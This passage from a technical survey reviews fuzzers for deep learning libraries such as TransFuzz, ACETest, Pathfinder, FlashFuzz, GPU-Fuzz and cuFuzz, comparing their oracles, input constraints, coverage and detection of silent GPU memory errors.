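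However, VistaFuzz makes only single calls, so it cannot find a fault like the one that appeared only after a call to `torch.log`. Duan and colleagues also excluded functions that need substantial preparation by other functions.

### TransFuzz: a separate check for each test

All these fuzzers rely on a few general oracles, which can miss a result that is wrong on both the CPU and the GPU. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with TransFuzz, which uses a language model to write a check for each test.

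TransFuzz starts from 7,466 PyTorch bug reports with linked fixes. A language model extracts from each report the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and a check that can detect it. TransFuzz then ranks other functions by how similar their descriptions are to the faulty function's, much as DeepREL does, and tests ten at a time. The model adapts the conditions and the check to each function. Whenever a test reveals a bug, TransFuzz also tests the functions most similar to the one that failed.

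The adapted check can easily be wrong. One old report described compiled code in which `torch.mul` gave different results for a × b and b × a. TransFuzz applied the same check to `torch.fmod`, which computes remainders, and flagged a bug because swapping the arguments changed the result. But the result should change, since 7 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3 divided by 7 leaves 3.

To catch such mistakes, a model reviews each alarm in three steps. It compares the symptoms with those in the original report, then assesses whether the check would fail even if the function were correct, and finally whether the developers' reason for calling the old behavior a bug also applies to the new function. The second step caught the `fmod` mistake. In one set of test cases, 28.2 percent were real bugs. When a model reviewed them in a single step, only 30.8 percent of the cases it accepted were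 real, hardly better than accepting everything. With all the steps, that figure rose to 65.5 percent, and the procedure kept about 90 percent of the real bugs.

TransFuzz found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7, and 23 crashes in TensorFlow and MindSpore, Huawei's deep learning library. Comparing CPU and GPU results would have missed 30 of the 31 silent bugs. This is the clearest evidence that a better oracle can reveal faults that better inputs alone would not. It is weaker evidence about kernels, since 7 of the 31 were misleading messages and many others involved compiled code or random seeds.

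Even with the review, 28.6 percent of the silent-bug alarms were false. In one case, compiled code calculated different gradients from ordinary code. PyTorch's developers first gave the report high priority, but after several rounds of discussion decided the difference was acceptable rounding. DeepREL's report on `std_mean` was a similar case.

Zhang and colleagues also ran older fuzzers on PyTorch 2.6. DFuzz found 8 crashes, and DeepREL, though almost four years old, found 6. TitanFuzz and FreeFuzz found none. The team could not add all the target functions to FreeFuzz and DeepREL, so those two counts may be too low.

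### The state of the tensors in a chain

A program with the right calls in the right order may still miss a fault that depends on how the tensors are stored. Ge, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Deep Learning Framework Testing in Data Flow*, give an example from attention, a core calculation in language models. The same chain of operations gave the correct result when its tensors had separate memory, but exposed a bug when they shared memory. TitanFuzz would give both versions the same score if they had the same functions and links.

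FlowMuT returns to testing whole networks. It runs a network, records the values, shape, memory layout and sharing of every tensor that passes between operations, and uses these records to choose among 147 kinds of change. In tests on PyTorch and MindSpore, it found 79 bugs, compared with 28 for the best of three earlier whole-network tools. Developers confirmed 41 of the 55 reports about bugs that only FlowMuT had found.

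### Invalid programs, costs and known bugs

Many of the programs that language models write for these fuzzers fail. In TitanFuzz's PyTorch runs, 59 percent of the unique programs from Codex were valid, compared with 20 percent of those from InCoder. InCoder still produced valid programs faster, at 0.51 seconds each compared with 0.82 for Codex, because it is a much smaller model.

Each test now costs little. Running TransFuzz on PyTorch cost $89.07 for 35,909 test programs, or about a quarter of a cent each. Almost half of the total went on reading the old bug reports. DFuzz needed 2,839 model calls to prepare its initial PyTorch programs, while TitanFuzz needed 39,825, though neither figure includes later mutations. VistaFuzz's model ran on the team's own computer and took about 23 hours to process 7,718 functions. People still have to check the results. VistaFuzz flagged 121 cases, which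 the team checked by hand, discarding 47 and reporting the rest.

Training data complicates any test on known bugs. A model trained on GitHub may have seen a bug report along with the code that triggers the fault, and could reproduce it without being able to find bugs on its own. This does not affect the count of new bugs, but the confirmed bugs found by TitanFuzz and FuzzGPT each included 12 that developers already knew about.

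Duan and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing 27 PyTorch and TensorFlow bugs that developers fixed only after the versions under test were released. TitanFuzz used its original seed programs, which Codex had written years earlier, so it is unlikely to have benefited from prior knowledge of many of these bugs. TitanFuzz and VistaFuzz each found 12 of the bugs, DocTer found 7 and FreeFuzz found 5. Every bug could be triggered by a single call and produced a crash or an infinite or NaN result. TitanFuzz therefore missed 15 of the 27, although none required a chain of calls or a special oracle.

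## From 2023: input rules taken from native code, and coverage as a guide

Documentation often omits the rules for which arguments a kernel accepts, but the kernel's C++ checks encode many of them exactly. From 2023, researchers built fuzzers that extract these rules from the code or learn them by observing which inputs the library accepts. Another group asked whether ordinary coverage-guided fuzzing with good harnesses would do as well.

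### ACETest: reading the kernel's own checks

*ACETest* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) relies on two habits of library developers. They validate a kernel's input before the arithmetic, because the checks are the same for every device while the arithmetic differs. They also report failed checks by calling one of a few standard error functions. In PyTorch, for example, `TORCH_CHECK` raises an exception if its condition is false.

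ACETest builds a graph of the order in which a kernel's blocks of code can run. It works backwards from each error call, marking every block that can lead to that call. The marked blocks are the validation code. ACETest then lists the paths through them and keeps those that lead to the arithmetic rather than to an error. Finally, it collects the conditions an input must meet to follow each remaining path.

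Some values in this code, such as the number of processor threads, do not depend on the input. ACETest ignores them and follows only values that the caller controls. For a tensor, these are mainly the data type, the number of dimensions and the shape. ACETest leaves out the tensor's elements because few checks concern them and handling them takes a lot of computation.

### From a C++ check to a tensor

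A simplified version of PyTorch's `conv2d`, a two-dimensional convolution, serves as an example in a paper on another fuzzer, Pathfinder: Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Concolic Testing via Path-Condition Synthesis for Deep Learning Libraries*. The code requires this condition to be true:

```
input.size(1) == weight.size(1) * groups
```

Dimensions count from 0, so `input.size(1)` is the size of the image tensor's second dimension, its number of channels. The `groups` argument splits the channels into sets that the function processes separately, and `weight.size(1)` is the number of channels in each set. ACETest's method would turn this condition into a test as follows:

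1. It recognises `input`, `weight` and `groups` as values that the caller controls.
2. It replaces the two sizes and `groups` with the symbols a, b and g.
3. The caller controls both b and g, and therefore also their product. The comparison must be true on any path to the convolution, so ACETest records the constraint a = b × g.
4. It adds the other conditions on the path, for instance that both tensors have four dimensions and that g divides the first dimension of `weight` evenly.
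5. It passes all the constraints to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas. One solution is g = 2, b = 3 and a = 6, with `weight` of shape (4, 3, 2, 2) and `input` of shape (1, 6, 5, 5).
6. It fills `input` with 150 random numbers, fills `weight` in the same way, and writes a Python script that makes the call.

For the next test, ACETest adds a formula that rules out this solution and runs Z3 again. It also occasionally replaces a size or a number with an extremely large value. FreeFuzz could record that two sizes were both 16 in a working call, but not that they had to match. ACETest has that rule, so it can change both sizes together.

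Rules taken from code also help find missing checks. If developers forgot to check an argument, ACETest finds no constraint on it and can give it a harmful value, while the other arguments still pass their checks. But ACETest never deliberately generates inputs that fail an existing check, so it can miss bugs in the validation code.

### How much the constraints helped

Shi and colleagues tested 610 functions in TensorFlow 2.9.0 and 485 in PyTorch 1.13.0, each of which calls one native operation. To isolate the effect of the constraints, they also ran ACETest without them, and ran DocTer's rules with ACETest's argument types and input generator.

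| Tool | Inputs accepted, TensorFlow | Inputs accepted, PyTorch | Crashes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocTer | 12.4% | 18.3% | 57 |
| DocTer's rules in ACETest | 22.0% | 31.4% | About 70 |
| ACETest without constraints | 24.2% | 32.0% | 109 |
| ACETest | 32.5% | 43.7% | 168 |

Without constraints, ACETest kept more than half of its lead over DocTer in the share of inputs the libraries accepted. Shi and colleagues attribute DocTer's low rates to wrong or missing argument types in the documentation; ACETest reads the types from the code. Adding the constraints raised ACETest's acceptance rate by 8 percentage points in TensorFlow and 12 in PyTorch, and exposed 59 more crashes. The libraries still rejected most of its inputs.

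ACETest's crashes included 108 new bugs. Developers confirmed 87 and had fixed 35 by the time of the paper, and five received CVEs. One of the bugs was in TensorFlow's `Conv2D`, whose check on the output shape involves at least five arguments. None of the other tools produced an input that passed this check, but they found 60 crashes that ACETest missed. DeepREL found only 3 crashes, partly because the experiment excluded disagreements between functions, which had revealed most of DeepREL's earlier bugs.

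The team reviewed the constraints for 25 kernels in each library by hand. Every constraint was correct, but ACETest had captured only 87 percent of the checks in TensorFlow and 68 percent in PyTorch. It treats each loop as if it ran once, so it misses some checks inside loops. Because the whole library is too large to analyse, it also compiles each kernel's file with only selected others, which leaves out some functions the kernel calls.

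### Pathfinder: inferring conditions from runs

Pathfinder, presented in 2025, infers the conditions by running a function on various inputs and recording which branches each one takes. It then looks for a formula that separates the inputs that took one branch from those that took the other.

Suppose a four-dimensional tensor passes `conv2d`'s check on the number of dimensions, and a three-dimensional tensor then fails it. Duet, a program that constructs formulas from examples, might produce the condition "more than three dimensions". If a five-dimensional tensor then fails, Pathfinder can refine the condition to "exactly four". Pathfinder uses Z3 to generate new inputs that satisfy the conditions inferred so far, and each run supplies another example.

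The inferred conditions can be quite different from the real ones. For the channel rule, a = b × g, Pathfinder inferred

3 − a ≥ g + b

If all three numbers are positive, the only solution is a = b = g = 1. This satisfies the real rule, so the call reaches the convolution, but the formula excludes valid combinations such as 6 = 3 × 2. Pathfinder's method allows such errors but is faster than symbolic execution, an exact method that would track a formula for every variable as the program runs. That is very slow in a library of this size. Kim and colleagues also note that solvers have difficulty with products of unknowns, which are common in these checks.

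Pathfinder tested the C++ versions of 946 PyTorch functions and 517 TensorFlow functions and found 61 crashes. Developers confirmed 59 of them as new and fixed 32. The confirmed bugs included 10 segmentation faults, 8 reads or writes outside a block of allocated memory, and 35 failed internal assertions. Developers changed a kernel to fix 21 of the 32, which is clearer evidence of native defects than most of the earlier fuzzers provide.

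The comparison with earlier tools on PyTorch also shows that the share of valid inputs predicts coverage poorly. Each row compares two tools on the functions or kernels that both could test, for 20 minutes each.

| Other fuzzer | Valid inputs, other fuzzer | Valid inputs, Pathfinder | Kernel branches, other fuzzer | Kernel branches, Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeFuzz | 15.2% | 57.2% | 41,850 | 92,208 |
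| ACETest | 59.9% | 63.1% | 26,047 | 69,772 |
| DeepREL | 89.1% | 58.5% | 85,859 | 91,314 |
| TitanFuzz | 69.7% | 58.0% | 59,917 | 97,521 |
| IvySyn | 97.0% | 49.4% | 24,322 | 47,114 |

IvySyn's inputs were almost all valid, yet they covered only about half as many branches as Pathfinder's. DeepREL, which does not analyze the code, covered 94 percent as many as Pathfinder. This may partly be because DeepREL also calls functions related to the one under test, and the count includes their branches.

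On TensorFlow, Pathfinder had no clear lead after 20 minutes, so the team extended the runs to an hour. By then it had covered 6 percent more branches than ACETest and 8 percent more than TitanFuzz. TensorFlow's code often takes different branches on identical inputs, which makes it harder for a method to learn from branches.

Pathfinder also missed bugs that other tools found. Some bugs occurred only with values outside the ranges it uses, and others existed only in the Python version of a function. PyTorch's `affine_grid`, for example, duplicates its shape checks in Python and C++, so a mistake in one copy may not appear in the other.

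### Centaur: learning rules from accepted inputs

Some checks are hard for both tools. For example, PyTorch's `torch.add` accepts two tensors of different shapes if they follow the broadcasting rule. Starting from the last dimension, each pair of sizes must be equal, or one must be 1 or missing. Shapes (5, 3, 4, 1) and (3, 1, 1) meet this rule, while (3, 4) and (2, 4) do not. The C++ code checks this in a single line, but that line is inside a loop and several function calls below `torch.add`.

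*Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (January 2026) introduces Centaur, which learned this rule without analysing the C++ code. Centaur gives a language model the function's documentation, a set of its error messages and a strict grammar for writing rules. The model proposes about 93 candidate rules per function within a minute. The model also supplies some valid calls, and Centaur keeps a rule only if all of these calls satisfy it. Z3 then turns the remaining rules into descriptions of valid inputs, from which Centaur draws concrete tensors.

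A rule that fits a few examples may be false in general, just as two functions may agree on all of DeepREL's recorded inputs and differ elsewhere. Centaur therefore removes one rule at a time, generates 30 inputs without it, and discards the rule if the library accepts no fewer inputs than it did with the rule. This should also help find missing checks, because Centaur will tend to discard a rule that the library does not enforce and can then generate inputs that break it. With only 30 inputs per test, Centaur will sometimes keep or discard a rule by chance.

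Centaur's rules averaged 94 percent for both precision and recall when measured against hand-written rules for 30 functions. The team chose functions for which Centaur had produced fewer than 15 constraints, so the result may not hold for the most complicated ones. Over 98 percent of Centaur's inputs were valid in both libraries, at least 28 percentage points more than for ACETest, Pathfinder or TitanFuzz.

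The gain in coverage was much smaller. In runs of three minutes per function, Centaur covered 203 more branches than TitanFuzz, 150 more than ACETest and 9,608 more than Pathfinder. Pathfinder improves as it collects examples, so three minutes puts it at a disadvantage. Centaur found 26 new bugs. When the paper appeared, developers had confirmed 18 of them and fixed one.

### Predicting which inputs are valid

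A fuzzer can also predict whether the library will accept an input without using explicit rules. In *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (February 2026), Molina, Naziri and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 183 functions. They ran each function on 10,000 generated inputs, labelled each input as accepted or rejected, and trained standard classifiers on the tensors' shapes and the other arguments. They then used the best classifier to filter ACETest's inputs before running them.

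For TensorFlow's `SigmoidGrad`, ACETest ran 5,000 inputs in 31 seconds without the filter, and 235 were valid. With the filter, it ran only 332 inputs, 143 of them valid, and the whole process took 10 seconds instead of 32. The filter discarded 92 valid inputs but roughly doubled the number of valid inputs tested per second.

Over the 41 functions that both projects covered, the average share of valid inputs rose from 29.1 to 60.7 percent. But the number of valid inputs per second fell from 58.3 to 42, because the filter takes time and rejects some valid inputs. On the 31 functions where fewer than 40 percent of ACETest's inputs were valid, the rate rose from 13.4 to 17.9 per second.

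The classifiers' reported accuracy was over 91 percent, but a program that rejected every input would have been right about 83 percent of the time, because only about one training input in six was valid. For `torch.bmm`, which multiplies batches of matrices, random generation produced on average four valid inputs in 10,000, too few to learn from. The classifier for `torch.dot` did well in training but recognised none of the 181 valid inputs in a new set of 50,000.

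A filter can also reject inputs that expose bugs. Molina and colleagues took 40 bugs found by ACETest and could train classifiers for the functions behind 22 of them. These classifiers would have let through 72 percent of the bug-triggering inputs, or 91 percent for functions where at least a tenth of the training inputs were valid.

### FlashFuzz: harnesses written by a language model

ACETest and Centaur gather input rules before they test. libFuzzer doesn't need these rules because it is guided by coverage, but it needs a harness for every function. For FlashFuzz, which appeared in September 2025, Qin and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to write these harnesses in C++.

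FlashFuzz gives the model the function's documentation, a template for the harness, and helper functions that turn bytes into tensors. It then compiles the generated harness and checks that it calls the intended function. If either step fails, FlashFuzz adds a description of the problem to the prompt and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The model builds the documented rules into the code, so almost any string of bytes becomes an input that satisfies them. For TensorFlow's `Conv2D`, the code gives the image and filter tensors four dimensions each, sets the first and last strides to 1, and copies the number of channels from the image tensor to the filter.

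In the earlier `torch.fmod` example, the first byte of the input was 0x13 (19), which selected 32-bit floating point, so the 12 elements took up 48 bytes. If libFuzzer changes that byte to 0x14, the type becomes an 8-bit integer, so the elements take up only 12 bytes and their values change too.

The original input used 58 bytes, and FlashFuzz limits every input to 128. When the bytes run out, the harness fills the remaining elements with 1. A tensor of shape (15, 15), the largest with two dimensions under the default limits, has 225 elements. The bytes after the first 10 hold only 29 complete 32-bit elements, so at least 195 of the 225 are 1. A kernel that fails only on varied data in a larger tensor would probably pass. The default limits also exclude tensors with many dimensions, which had crashed some kernels in IvySyn's tests.

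FlashFuzz produced working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Most failures were harnesses that would not compile. In all ten sampled harnesses that did not call the intended function, the model had used a similar one instead.

### What FlashFuzz found

Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with three other fuzzers on the functions they shared, for 10 minutes each. The table gives the proportion of valid inputs.

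| Other fuzzer | Shared functions, PyTorch | Other fuzzer | FlashFuzz | Shared functions, TensorFlow | Other fuzzer | FlashFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 284 | 53.1% | 66.4% | 519 | 38.6% | 95.2% |
| Pathfinder | 529 | 61.9% | 63.0% | 478 | 17.7% | 94.8% |
| TitanFuzz | 469 | 61.2% | 65.8% | 643 | 54.2% | 92.1% |

The TensorFlow figures favour FlashFuzz because it calls the C++ code directly, bypassing the checks that TensorFlow makes only in Python. In PyTorch, the shares are close.

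The paper reports that FlashFuzz covered 101 to 213 percent more kernel branches than other fuzzers, but that range cannot hold for every comparison. In TensorFlow, its lead over TitanFuzz was marginal throughout, and its lead over ACETest was marginal after the first three minutes. TitanFuzz used 60,000 valid programs, while FlashFuzz used 54.5 million valid inputs. A varied program can evidently reach as much new code as hundreds of small changes to one tensor.

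The difference in crashes was clearer. On newer releases, PyTorch 2.7.0 and TensorFlow 2.19.0, the counts were as follows.

| Other fuzzer | Its crashes, PyTorch | FlashFuzz, PyTorch | Its crashes, TensorFlow | FlashFuzz, TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 0 | 5 | 3 | 21 |
| Pathfinder | 0 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| TitanFuzz | 1 | 17 | 13 | 25 |

In longer runs of eight hours per function, FlashFuzz found 42 new bugs, 20 in PyTorch and 22 in TensorFlow. Developers had fixed eight by the time of the paper. They rejected another four PyTorch reports because the behaviour matched the documentation or the difference between CPU and GPU was acceptable. Of the 42 bugs, 14 were differences between CPU and GPU results, and most of the rest were crashes. A kernel that reads past the end of a tensor without crashing could therefore escape detection, especially if both devices return the same result.

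### Why each crash goes back through Python

A crash in a C++ harness may be caused by the harness itself. Faulty harnesses have caused false crash reports at rates of up to 94 percent, according to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of fuzzing C and C++ software in general. When Sheng and colleagues offered AI-generated harnesses and bug reports to 50 open-source projects, 58 percent never replied. Those that did worried mainly about the many false reports from earlier tools. Under one of the study's rules, a crash counts only if a program using the library's public functions can reproduce it.

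FlashFuzz follows the same principle. Qin and colleagues rerun the crashing input, inspect the harness, and then use a chatbot to help translate the bytes into an equivalent Python call. If Python rejects the arguments or the call finishes normally, they do not report the crash. This process takes 10 to 30 minutes for each suspected bug.

The check removes both harness errors and real native faults that Python callers cannot trigger. FlashFuzz's count of 42 bugs therefore does not measure how many kernels contain faults that are unreachable from Python, even though its harnesses can reach some of those faults. Harnesses that start in C++ also cannot find faults in the Python layer.

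### Does coverage guidance help?

FlashFuzz's results seem to contradict two earlier experiments. Christou and colleagues had found that IvySyn, which ignores coverage, crashed more kernels than the coverage-guided Atheris, even when both had the argument types. Kim and colleagues ran libFuzzer on 661 PyTorch functions for 20 minutes each, and it covered substantially fewer branches than Pathfinder. In Qin and colleagues' FlashFuzz study, libFuzzer covered more than Pathfinder.

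The harnesses are a more likely cause of the difference than the fuzzing engine, because Atheris is itself built on libFuzzer. The harnesses in the IvySyn experiment supplied types but no rules about shapes or values. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage feedback does not help while every mutation fails the same check, because no input reaches new code. A harness that satisfies the checks from the start avoids this problem.

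Qin and colleagues' own tests support this explanation. On 100 selected functions per library, removing the documentation from the model's prompt reduced coverage by 21 percent in PyTorch and 56 percent in TensorFlow. Removing only the helper functions reduced it by more than half in both libraries. Removing both reduced PyTorch coverage by 83 percent, easily enough to reverse the result of a comparison with another fuzzer.

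The comparisons also differed in speed and in the competing fuzzer. Atheris worked through Python, where collecting coverage can be slow, while FlashFuzz ran in the same process as the C++ code. FlashFuzz tried about 930 PyTorch inputs per second on the functions it shared with ACETest. IvySyn's team counted crashes in older releases, and its input pools contained extreme values chosen from past bugs. A fuzzer with such values may not need coverage to find a simple missing check.

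None of these experiments isolates the effect of coverage. FlashFuzz combines coverage feedback with fast execution and harnesses that contain many of the input rules. Qin and colleagues did not run the same harnesses with the feedback switched off. Their results show that libFuzzer works well on these libraries with a good harness, but random bytes fed to the same harness might have found many of the same crashes.

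## 2026: memory errors on the GPU that cause no crash

FlashFuzz and most earlier fuzzers rely on crashes to find memory errors, but a CUDA kernel can write outside its tensor without crashing and still return an ordinary result to Python. Two tools from 2026, GPU-Fuzz and cuFuzz, look for such errors with NVIDIA's compute-sanitizer, a set of programs that check memory accesses on the GPU.

### Why Python receives no error

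A GPU runs a kernel as many threads at once, and each thread typically handles one element of a tensor. Threads start in blocks of a fixed size, so there are often more threads than elements. For 1,000 elements and blocks of 256 threads, the library starts four blocks, or 1,024 threads. Each thread calculates its number, counting from 0, and should do nothing if that number is 1,000 or more. If a bug lets thread 1,000 continue, that thread writes just past the end of the tensor.

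NVIDIA's *Better Bug Detection* gives an example of this mistake, in which a kernel multiplies an array of 512 numbers by 3 and also changes the memory after the array. The program finishes normally and prints the right results. The hardware can stop a kernel that uses an address with no memory behind it, but the address just past one array often belongs to another array.

PyTorch's memory management makes a crash even less likely. PyTorch obtains large blocks of GPU memory, divides them among tensors and keeps freed pieces for reuse. According to PyTorch's *CUDA semantics* (2017), it also rounds sizes up to multiples of 512 bytes. A tensor of five 32-bit numbers needs only 20 bytes, so a kernel could write 123 extra numbers after it without touching another tensor. A longer overrun might change the values of a neighbouring tensor, and the program would go wrong only when it used that tensor.

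Even when the GPU reports an error, it may appear during a later call that is not at fault, because Python normally queues GPU operations and continues before they have run. A PyTorch setting makes Python wait for each operation, which helps with debugging.

AddressSanitizer checks only memory accesses by CPU code, so it doesn't detect these errors, and Christou and colleagues could not use it on four of IvySyn's crashes. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis explain in *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) that CUDA has no equivalent because NVIDIA's GPU libraries and compilers are closed source. FreeFuzz's comparison of CPU and GPU results can also miss an illegal write, since it checks only what the function returns and the write may have damaged other data.

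### What compute-sanitizer checks

NVIDIA's *Compute Sanitizer* describes four tools, which a tester runs one at a time:

- **memcheck**, the default, reports accesses outside allocated memory and misaligned accesses, such as a four-byte number at an address that is not a multiple of four.
- **racecheck** reports data races, in which two threads use the same location without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. It covers only shared memory, a small, fast area that the threads of one block have in common.
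- **initcheck** reports reads of memory that the program has not yet written to. By default it covers only global memory, the GPU's main memory, where tensors are stored.
- **synccheck** reports misuse of the instructions that make threads wait for each other.

All four work on compiled programs, so they don't need the source code. Only memcheck looks for illegal addresses. Before each access, it checks that the address is in memory the program has allocated and not freed, but it doesn't check that the address belongs to the right array. In NVIDIA's example, memcheck reports the access to the 513th number. When the program creates a second array that happens to lie directly after the first, memcheck reports no errors, although the kernel still makes the same out-of-bounds access.

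PyTorch's memory blocks can hide errors in the same way. PyTorch's *Add env variable to bypass CUDACachingAllocator for debugging* records that memcheck's predecessor missed the bad accesses in a real memory corruption bug because many of them landed inside a valid block. The developers added a setting that makes PyTorch request memory separately for each tensor.

*Towards Standardized Evaluation of GPU Memory Safety with GMSBench* (Singh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on 149 small CUDA programs, each with one deliberate error. Of the 144 programs with errors other than data races, memcheck caught 18. It detected overruns that crossed a gap of freed memory but usually missed those that went straight into another array. It also caught memory being used immediately after it was freed, but not once a new array occupied the same address. The team chose many of the cases to expose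 blind spots, so 18 out of 144 doesn't estimate the share of real bugs memcheck finds. Still, the results show that a clean memcheck report is weak evidence that a kernel stayed within its tensor.

NVIDIA offers two partial remedies. An option called padding leaves a forbidden gap after each allocation, which uses extra memory. Since CUDA 13.1, the compiler can also attach the start and end of an array to every pointer into it, so that a check can catch an overrun into a neighbour. This requires recompiling the code.

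### GPU-Fuzz: valid calls with unusual parameters

GPU-Fuzz runs ordinary Python calls under compute-sanitizer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Fuzz*, argue that memory errors in kernels depend mainly on combinations of parameters, such as a tensor's shape and the size of a filter. They wrote down the rules for each operation as formulas. For a convolution, the main formula gives the output size along one dimension:

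output = (input + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

Here P is the padding added at each end, K is the size of the filter, D is the dilation (the spacing between the filter's elements) and S is the stride. With an input of 128, a filter of 5, and padding, dilation and stride all equal to 1, the output size is

(128 + 2 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 126

Other constraints rule out meaningless combinations, for example by requiring the input to be larger than the filter.

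GPU-Fuzz passes the constraints to Z3, the solver ACETest also uses. Z3 tends to return values at the edge of what the constraints allow, such as 0 for a number that must be at least 0. To get more varied values, GPU-Fuzz picks one parameter at random after each solution and forbids its current value. If the first solution has a stride of 10 and a filter of 3, the next might have to use a different stride, and the one after that a different filter as well. GPU-Fuzz also applies a hash function, which scrambles a number's bits, and forbids any value with the same hash as the old one. Li and colleagues report that this makes the solutions more varied, but they give no results without it.

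GPU-Fuzz then translates each solution into calls to PyTorch, TensorFlow and PaddlePaddle, a deep learning library from the Chinese company Baidu. For instance, the number of output channels becomes `out_channels` in PyTorch and `filters` in TensorFlow. If compute-sanitizer reports an error, GPU-Fuzz saves the logs.

### What GPU-Fuzz found

Li and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs, 7 in PyTorch, 2 in TensorFlow and 4 in PaddlePaddle. Developers had confirmed 12 and fixed one of these by the time of the paper. Seven of the 13 were memory violations, and five of those, all in PyTorch, were silent. The silent ones were three writes outside global memory allocations, a misaligned write and an illegal read of shared memory. The other six, which included integer overflows and invalid kernel launch settings, produced errors.

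One PyTorch bug, in a transposed convolution, has a similar cause to the invented defect in `pick_row`. The C++ code computes the number of elements as a 64-bit integer, copies it into a 32-bit integer, and uses the truncated value to decide how many threads to start. Li and colleagues describe the resulting write as silent in their case study, but their list of bugs records an error returned by a GPU library. The count of five excludes this bug.

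The team also compared GPU-Fuzz with NNSmith, a 2023 fuzzer that generates whole neural networks to test deep learning compilers. They ran each tool on PyTorch five times, for four hours each time, and got these averages:

| | NNSmith | GPU-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 19,063 | 51,860 |
| Total findings | 296 | 106 |
| Inconsistent results | 293 | 0 |
| Exceptions | 3 | 0 |
| Memory errors | 0 | 26 |
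| Configuration errors | 0 | 80 |

NNSmith had almost three times as many findings, but none were memory errors. These numbers probably count failing tests rather than separate bugs, because GPU-Fuzz found only six different memory violations in PyTorch over the whole study. Li and colleagues do not state whether they ran NNSmith's tests under compute-sanitizer. If they did not, the tests could have caused silent memory errors that went unrecorded.

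### A route without a trigger or a sign

Earlier fuzzers missed these faults because they did not try the right parameters, had no way to detect the fault, or both. The faults were within their reach, since GPU-Fuzz triggered all of them through ordinary Python calls, many to popular functions. One of the silent writes was in two-dimensional adaptive average pooling, and DeepREL had found a missing check in the three-dimensional version years before.

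Finding the five silent faults required a GPU memory checker. The parameters probably mattered too, because an integer overflow, for instance, needs much larger numbers than FreeFuzz's preset values or the default limits in FlashFuzz's harnesses provide. But ACETest had already used Z3 to generate valid and occasionally extreme arguments for more than a thousand functions. Running its tests under compute-sanitizer would show how much GPU-Fuzz's method of choosing parameters adds, but Li and colleagues did not make that comparison.

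GPU-Fuzz covers only a small part of each library. Two of its developers spent about a month extracting 45 constraints for 13 operators by their count, and each new family of operations takes another 100 to 150 lines of code. The tests used PyTorch 2.3.1, a version from 2024, although VistaFuzz's tests, also in 2026, used version 2.12. Some of the bugs may no longer exist in current releases. The paper does not mention turning off PyTorch's reuse of memory blocks, so memcheck may have missed overruns that stayed inside a block. Like AddressSanitizer, compute-sanitizer misses purely numerical errors.

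### cuFuzz: whole programs and several checkers

Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, who work at NVIDIA, designed cuFuzz for CUDA programs in general. It changes a program's input file and runs the whole program, including the CPU code that prepares the data and starts the kernels. It works in a loop:

1. AFL++, a widely used coverage-guided fuzzer, changes an input and runs the program on it.
2. cuFuzz records which code the input reached on the CPU and on the GPU. For the GPU, it uses NVBit, a tool that adds instructions to compiled kernels as they load, so it needs no source code.
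3. If the input reached new code on either device, cuFuzz keeps it for further changes.
4. It also runs the selected inputs again under AddressSanitizer, memcheck, racecheck and initcheck, each in a separate process, because NVBit and NVIDIA's checkers cannot share one.

The similarly named *CuFuzz* (2026) instead converts CUDA programs into CPU code so that CPU sanitizers can check them. Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis object that this is slow, cannot reproduce behaviour specific to GPU hardware, and does not work on closed-source libraries.

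cuFuzz found 43 new bugs in tests on nine open-source programs and five small programs that call NVIDIA's closed-source libraries. Of these bugs, 19 were in NVIDIA's libraries.

| Kind of bug | Number | How cuFuzz detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal access to GPU memory | 13 | memcheck |
| Read of uninitialised GPU memory | 12 | initcheck |
| Data race in shared memory | 5 | racecheck |
| Buffer overflow in CPU memory | 9 | AddressSanitizer |
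| Other fault in CPU code | 4 | Crash |

Developers have fixed 40 of the 43 and confirmed the other three. Those three are in cuDNN, the library that PyTorch uses for many convolutions.

More than half of the 30 GPU bugs were races or uninitialised reads, which memcheck does not look for. Neither requires an illegal address. If one thread writes a partial sum to shared memory and another reads it without waiting, the second thread may get the new value or the old one, depending on which runs first. An uninitialised read returns whatever an earlier calculation left in memory, and if that is zero, the result may be correct. Comparing CPU and GPU results would reveal either fault only on runs where it changed the answer enough.

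In the experiments, the checkers made a much larger difference than GPU coverage. With its standard settings, cuFuzz found 36 of the 43 bugs. It found 30 without GPU coverage and only 9, all in CPU code, without the checkers. But on inputs that started a kernel, memcheck reduced runs per second by 39 percent and racecheck by 66 percent. When cuFuzz ran every input through all the checkers, it found only 28 bugs in the 24 hours allowed.

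### Why cuFuzz runs the CPU code as well

Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis wrote separate harnesses for 22 kernels in the nine open-source programs to see what testing kernels directly, as IvySyn does, would miss or misreport. The harnesses found only 6 of the 14 GPU bugs that cuFuzz had found there and raised 16 false alarms. Most of the false alarms came from combinations of values that the CPU code would never pass to the kernel, such as a number of blocks that did not match the size of the data.

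One of the missed bugs began in CPU code, where an image-resizing program did not check whether its GPU memory allocation had succeeded. If a large image needed too much memory, the program launched the kernel anyway, and the kernel read from an invalid address. The harness for that kernel checked its own allocations, so it could not reproduce the fault. The developers have since fixed the program.

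An API-level fuzzer that starts from Python also runs the CPU code, so it avoids this kind of false alarm. But Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis did not run cuFuzz on PyTorch. Their cuDNN program takes six numbers that describe a convolution, and they did not look for a PyTorch call that would cause the same race or uninitialised reads.

### Closed vendor libraries

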